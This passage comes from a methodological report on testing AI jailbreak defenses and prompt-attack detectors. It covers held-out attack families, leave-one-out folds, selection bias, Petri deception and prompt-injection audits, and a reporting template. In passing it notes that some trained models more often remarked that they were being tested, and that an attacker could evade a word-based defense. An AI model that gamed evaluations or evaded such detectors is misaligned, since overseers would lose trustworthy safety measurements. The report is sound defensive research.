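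The designer could also skip the selection family and choose among finished methods using fresh prompts from the development families. The results on image classifiers suggest that this may work about as well. The final test could then use a fifth family, which would narrow the interval from ±24 to about ±19 points.

Encoding and translation may be closely related families for a defense that reads only plain English. If one goes into development and the other into the final test, the test will be easier than it looks. One solution is to group related families, then assign the groups at random before the search starts. Random assignment also prevents the designer from saving the easiest families for the test.

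If the defense fails on a test family and the designer adds that family to development, the next version will need a new family for testing. Using only two of the four test families at first makes the first test less precise, but leaves the other two for testing the repaired defense.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out uses every family for both development and testing, but never for both in the same search. Each fold leaves out one family, so the method takes little compute when a fold only requires training a simple classifier. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with activation probes on 17 datasets of prompt attacks and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the usual same-dataset split overstated the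 AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Results varied much more across folds than the average suggests. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the Llama probe's detection rate ranged from 43% to 99%. Its highest rate was on InjecAgent, where a probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught no attacks. A test with only one or two held-out datasets could have led to very different conclusions, depending on which datasets were chosen.

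Fomin left out individual datasets rather than whole attack families. When AdvBench was left out, for example, the probe could still train on harmful requests from HarmBench. Showing that a probe generalizes to a new technique requires leaving every dataset that uses that technique out of training. Fomin also warns that the results depend on which datasets are in the collection, and that datasets built in similar ways make generalization look better than it is.

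Selection can bias this kind of test too. To compare models, Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its average accuracy on the left-out datasets. Because those datasets helped select the probe, the reported figures are probably slightly too high. The threshold for calling something an attack needs the same care. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that sets one threshold at a low false-positive rate and leaves out one dataset at a time to check whether the threshold still works.

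An automated search must be rerun for each fold, because the agents' ideas depend on the scores they have seen. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours in their April study, so eight such searches would cost about $144,000. They would also produce eight different defenses. To release a single defense developed on all eight families, the designer needs a ninth search, which brings the total to about $162,000 and leaves no unseen family for testing the result. The eight scores estimate how well this kind of search handles a family left out of development, so they are only indirect evidence about the released defense.

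A smaller search makes the design cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 per agent-hour for the models that ran their agents. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, and eight such searches about $7,700, excluding GPUs.

To test whether a search would have found its winning recipe without one family's scores, the designer has to repeat the search without those scores. Searching once with all eight families and then retraining the recipe eight times, leaving out one family's training examples each time, takes only four GPU-hours at half an hour per run. But this tests only whether the recipe needs those examples, because the search has already used scores from all eight families. With separate searches, the designer also has to clear the agents' memory files, leaderboard and shared forum between folds. Otherwise, a later search can copy what an earlier one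 learned from the family that is now left out.

A compromise is to leave out two families at a time, so that four searches test all eight families for about $72,000 at the April price. Each search has one family fewer to learn from than with leave-one-family-out, so the results may slightly understate performance. Pairing related families also prevents a search from learning from a family closely related to one it is tested on.

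## Reading near and far scores together

However the designer divides the families, the finished method has a development score, a near score and one or more far scores. A drop from one score to the next can be misleading because some test sets are harder for every model, so the designer should report each score alongside the untreated model's score on the same items.

### How much of a fall comes from harder items

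With the invented jailbreak defense, the model refused 90% of fresh prompts that used familiar attacks and 80% of prompts from four unseen attack families. Suppose it also refused 95% of development prompts, and that without the defense it had the scores below.

| Test | Untreated | With the defense | Gain in points | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 60% | 95% | 35 | 88% |
| Near | 60% | 90% | 30 | 75% |
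| Far | 55% | 80% | 25 | 56% |

The untreated model does equally well on the development and near prompts, so the near prompts are probably no harder. Apart from sampling error, the treated model's 5-point drop from the development prompts to the near prompts is a selection gap.

The far prompts do seem harder, which could explain part of the further 10-point fall. On near prompts, the defense cuts the attack success rate by three quarters, from 40% to 10%. The same proportional cut on far prompts would lower the rate from 45% to about 11%, for a refusal rate of 89%. By this calculation, harder prompts account for about 1 of the 10 points, and the defense's weaker effect accounts for the other 9.

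Comparing gains in points gives a different answer. If the defense added 30 points everywhere, it would refuse 85% of far prompts, so harder prompts would account for 5 points. But a fixed gain can't hold in general, since an untreated score of 75% would become 105%. Calculating from headroom is usually more sensible, and printing the untreated scores lets readers do either calculation.

The untreated model is also only one measure of difficulty, since some prompts may be easy for it and hard for every defense. Recht and colleagues compared many models, which gave them a firmer basis for attributing the lower accuracy on their new test set to harder images. They also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. A designer can get some of this evidence by running two or three published defenses on both sets.

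Untreated scores for each family are more informative still. Suppose they were as follows:

| Unseen family | Untreated | With the defense | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 92% | 79% |
| B | 55% | 81% | 58% |
| C | 50% | 58% | 16% |
| D | 53% | 89% | 77% |

Without family C, the defense would close 71% of the far headroom, nearly as much as on the near prompts. Most of the shift gap therefore comes from this one technique. The defense's gain against it is 8 points, with an interval of about ±9, so the true gain could be zero. The designer should find out how family C differs from the other families before concluding that the defense generalizes poorly.

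### Four patterns of passing and failing

A pass needs to be defined before the search, for example as a gain that closes at least half the headroom and has an interval that excludes zero. If the interval for a far result runs from no gain to a large gain, the result is inconclusive, and the next step is to add more families.

| Near | Far | What it suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The method works under both sets of conditions | Rule out false gains, then look at each family |
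| Pass | Fail | The method depends on something in the development conditions, or the far test can't register its effect | Work through the causes in the next table |
| Fail | Pass | Chance, an easier far set, a faulty near set or a leak | Repeat both tests on fresh items and look for far items in the training data |
| Fail | Fail | The development score was luck or memorization, or the final training run went wrong | Retrain with a new seed and rescore on the development set |

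A method can pass both the near and far tests without making the model safer in any useful way. In their week-long search on GLM-4-32B, Chen and colleagues rejected the submission with the highest safety score because it refused too many harmless requests. It scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted submission, and did better on nine of the ten failures. They also rejected models that had become incoherent, since a judge would find nothing harmful in their output, and models that more often remarked that they were being tested. Near and far tests for harmful behavior would miss all three problems.

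Fomin's prompt-attack detectors did well on near tests but much worse on datasets left out of training. On official test splits from the training sources, the Llama detector's AUC was 0.997, no lower than in cross-validation, so a larger near test would not have exposed the weakness. Across the six datasets with official splits, leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

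The oddest result is failing the near set but passing the far one. Before treating this as a discovery, the designer should check whether test data leaked into training. In the ten-failure study, 88% of the methods trained on some public dataset, and public datasets can unintentionally overlap with a test set.

When both tests fail, retraining with a new seed separates two explanations. If the development score stays high, the recipe has probably fitted the development items, and if it drops, the original run was lucky. Both are more likely when the development set is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes image datasets in which each minority group had only two validation examples. A long search over settings can produce a model that gets both right by chance. The study's validation scores greatly overestimated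 test scores, and for the more complex datasets they sometimes pointed to the wrong settings.

### Why a method fails the far test

A far failure after a near pass has at least six possible causes, and several can operate at once.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the development data | Published methods gain on the far set but the winner doesn't, and the winner also fails on development questions rewritten in a new style |
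| A different mechanism | Methods developed on the far set work there but do nothing on the development set, and the model's responses go wrong in another way |
| A missing capability | The untreated model fails the same items even without the attack or pressure |
| Poor adaptation | A change of settings or prompt format restores the gain, with the method otherwise unchanged |
| Harder items | The untreated model and the published methods all score lower, in roughly the same order |
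| No room to improve | The untreated model is near the ceiling, or even training on correct labels gains almost nothing |

The designer can start with the checks that require no training. An untreated score near the maximum leaves little room to improve, as with the GPU program that already ran near the hardware's limit. Asking the far questions without the attack tests for a missing capability, and reading a few dozen responses often reveals a different mechanism. Poor adaptation takes longer to rule out because there is always another setting to try, which is also why the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was left unresolved.

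If the near score held up, any overfitting is probably to the style of the dataset rather than to particular items. Fomin devised a way to look for reliance on style in a simple classifier whose inputs are interpretable features of a model's activations. He trains the classifier on all the datasets, retrains it with each one left out in turn, and compares the weight on every feature:

retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

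A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.1, so its usefulness depends on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most heavily weighted features, depending on the model, were shortcuts that relied on one dataset in this way. Common remedies, including reweighting samples and balancing classes, did not close the gap between near and far scores.

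#### Splitting the fall into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a more formal way to divide a drop in performance among its possible causes. Its example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more of the people who were already hard to classify, because similar people have different chances of employment there, or because it has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia.

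The method compares the two groups on the cases they have in common. Applied to prompts, with equal numbers of near and far ones, it has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt comes from the far set.
2. Weight each near prompt by that probability, and each far prompt by one minus it. Prompts that could have come from either set then count most.
3. Calculate the defense's error rate on the weighted near prompts (S₁) and on the weighted far prompts (S₂).
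4. Divide the increase in error as follows:

far error − near error = (S₁ − near error) + (S₂ − S₁) + (far error − S₂)

Suppose the near error is 10%, S₁ is 12%, S₂ is 15% and the far error is 20%. Of the 10-point gap, 2 points come from a larger share of familiar prompts that were already hard, 3 from similar-looking prompts that now succeed more often, and 5 from unfamiliar prompts. Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each part. A designer can reweight the training data for the familiar hard cases. When similar inputs have different outcomes, the model may need new labels or extra information about each case. For the unfamiliar prompts, the designer can collect new examples.

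This works poorly when the two sets have little in common. If the classifier can tell every far prompt from every near one, there are hardly any shared prompts from which to estimate S₁ and S₂. Cai and colleagues also warn that the boundary between the first and last parts can be arbitrary. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the approach to subgroups. An expert decides beforehand how large a subgroup and how big a fall would matter, so that the analysis doesn't focus on small differences.

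### The Petri audits

In the ten-failure study, Chen and colleagues used Petri's improvised conversations as a final far test. The conversations ran for one, three or five turns, and a judge rated the worst behavior in each from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The winning method beat the untrained model on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

These audits change the scenario and the format but keep the mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it has could affect every score. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute ratings, since the same model judged every method.

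Chen and colleagues audited lower-ranked methods as well as the winner for deception and prompt injection, to find out whether methods with better development scores also do better in audits. They ranked the methods that had passed the capability check and improved the score on every development benchmark, then took four from each leaderboard and ran 100 three-turn audits on each method.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
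|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The bottom deception method made the model significantly worse in the audit, even though it had slightly improved every development benchmark. A barely positive development score is therefore weak evidence that a method makes a model safer.

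Development scores helped separate poor methods from decent ones. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the middle method scored slightly better than the winner, but the difference of 0.2 has an interval of about ±0.9, so either method could be safer.

Chen and colleagues offer three possible readings and have not run the experiments that would separate them:

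- **The benchmarks may have a ceiling.** Once a method satisfies them, higher scores may not correspond to anything the audit measures. Adding more varied benchmarks to the search would test this.
- **The models may have reached their limit.** All had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and each method had about half an hour of training. Repeating the comparison with larger models and longer training would help to show whether this matters.
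- **The returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale.** If each doubling of the development score lowers the audit score by the same amount, going from 5% to 40% of headroom closed brings three times the benefit of going from 40% to 80%. Auditing more methods, spaced evenly on that scale, would show whether the benefit really levels off.

Selection could also exaggerate the gap between the middle and the top of the leaderboard. Rescoring both methods on fresh items from the development sources would measure how much of the gap comes from selection.

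The two winners also had very different audit results, although both had closed about 80% of the development headroom. In the audits, the deception winner closed 28% of the gap between the untreated score and the safest possible rating of 1, and the prompt injection winner closed 86%. These percentages are only roughly comparable with the development figures, because the audits rated the worst moment in a conversation and the development sets measured the share of correct answers. Even so, someone who knew only the development scores would have expected the two methods to do about equally well in the audits.

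Another experiment in the same study also suggests that development scores can be a poor guide to how winners rank in the audit. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches but allowed only proposals that a judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner had a higher development score than the original but did worse in the audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar development scores, but the new one was much safer in the audit. This evidence is suggestive at best because there was only one new search for each failure.

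A designer who can run a few extra audits should include a method from the middle of the leaderboard. Methods in this study grew more complicated as the searches went on, so an earlier one that does equally well may be easier to understand and use. If the designer uses the audit to choose which method to release, though, they need another final test.

### When a near score predicts a far one

Image-recognition research once gave good reason to trust near scores. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's near accuracy against its far accuracy, using a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. On most pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Near accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in far accuracy between ImageNet and its replacement test set, and 98.4% between satellite photos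 from different years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it.

Two scores can be strongly correlated and still differ. For CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on a new test set was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points. A model with 95% on the old set would get about 88% on the new one, and a model with 90% would get about 79%. This linear fit is useful because it predicts how far accuracy will fall as well as how the models will rank.

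Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset of tissue images whose far test set comes from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the near test scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the far test. The variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten training runs.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found more exceptions inside datasets that seemed to follow the line. They looked for subsets of far examples on which models with higher near accuracy did worse. On a chest X-ray task, near and far accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across models, but on a subset containing about three quarters of the far images, the correlation was −0.60. In a text dataset for detecting toxic comments, such a subset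 made up about half of the far examples.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose these subsets to make the correlation as low as possible, a method that could make almost any dataset look bad. However, they chose the subsets using some models and checked them on others, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The selected examples also shared features. In wildlife photos, for instance, the animals were more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, unlike in the clear daylight photos used for training.

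The same thing could happen in a jailbreak test. Suppose 80% of far prompts contain openly alarming words and 20% don't. Defense A relies on those words and refuses 95% of the alarming prompts but 40% of the plain ones. Defense B refuses 88% of the alarming prompts and 60% of the plain ones. A has the better average, 84% against 82%, even though B refuses 50% more of the plain prompts. An attacker who noticed this would avoid alarming words.

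In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that label noise combined with features irrelevant to the task can also be enough to make near and far accuracy negatively correlated. Safety searches often use another language model to grade answers, so their labels probably contain some noise.

A strong line may even mean that the far test is too mild to expose reliance on shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions a far set must meet to do so. When a set meets them, the line disappears. Most of the leading datasets the paper examines still show the line, so good results on those datasets are weak evidence about whether a model uses shortcuts.

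#### One far score as a guide to another

If near scores are an unreliable guide, a designer might hope that one far test could stand in for the rest. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained OPT and OLMo2 models on one dataset and measured accuracy on seven others at many points during training. Since a better model tends to improve on everything, they removed that common effect in three steps:

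1. Predict each far score from the near score at the same point in training.
2. Subtract the prediction, leaving the amount by which the model did better or worse than expected.
3. Correlate these remainders between pairs of far datasets.

The correlations between far datasets followed no general pattern. Scores on the same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, got 86.0% on one far set and 49.7% on another, where guessing scores 50%. The experiment covers only one task and fairly old models, but it supports using several far sets instead of one large one.

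Methods that predict far accuracy from unlabeled data don't remove the need for a test either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail on datasets with strong misleading correlations, where a warning would be most useful.

A designer can still check whether near scores predict far scores in a particular search by plotting both for the published methods used in the transfer matrix, which takes no further training. A few points give only a rough estimate of the correlation. With eight methods, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.96. If the winner's far score is well below what the published methods' trend predicts from its near score, the winner probably relies on something specific to the development data and deserves a closer look, even if its far score is the highest.

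### A reporting template

A report should give each score with the claim it supports, so that readers don't have to infer one from the other. It should also state how many methods the search scored, how the designer chose the winner, what changed on each axis and whether anyone used a held-out score to change the method. Here is the template filled in for the invented defense, with invented figures for harmless requests:

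| Test | Untreated | With the defense | Headroom closed | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development prompts | 60% refused | 95% refused | 88% | The search found a method that scores well on these prompts |
| Near: 1,000 fresh prompts, familiar attacks | 60% refused | 90% ± 2 refused | 75% | On this model, the defense refuses about 90% of attacks like those in development |
| Far: four unseen families, 250 prompts each | 55% refused | 80% refused, ± 2 for these families and ± 24 for others | 56% | The defense refuses about 80% of attacks from these four families |
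| Worst unseen family | 50% refused | 58% ± 6 refused | 16% | An attacker who uses this technique succeeds about 42% of the time, and the defense may not help |
| 1,000 harmless requests that resemble attacks | 4% refused | 6% refused | – | The defense adds about 2 points of unnecessary refusals |
| Attackers who adapt to the defense | Not tested | Not tested | – | None |
| Other models | Not tested | Not tested | – | None |

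A fair one-sentence summary would be that, on this model, the defense raised refusals from 55% to 80% across four attack families absent from the search, but only from 50% to 58% on the hardest family.
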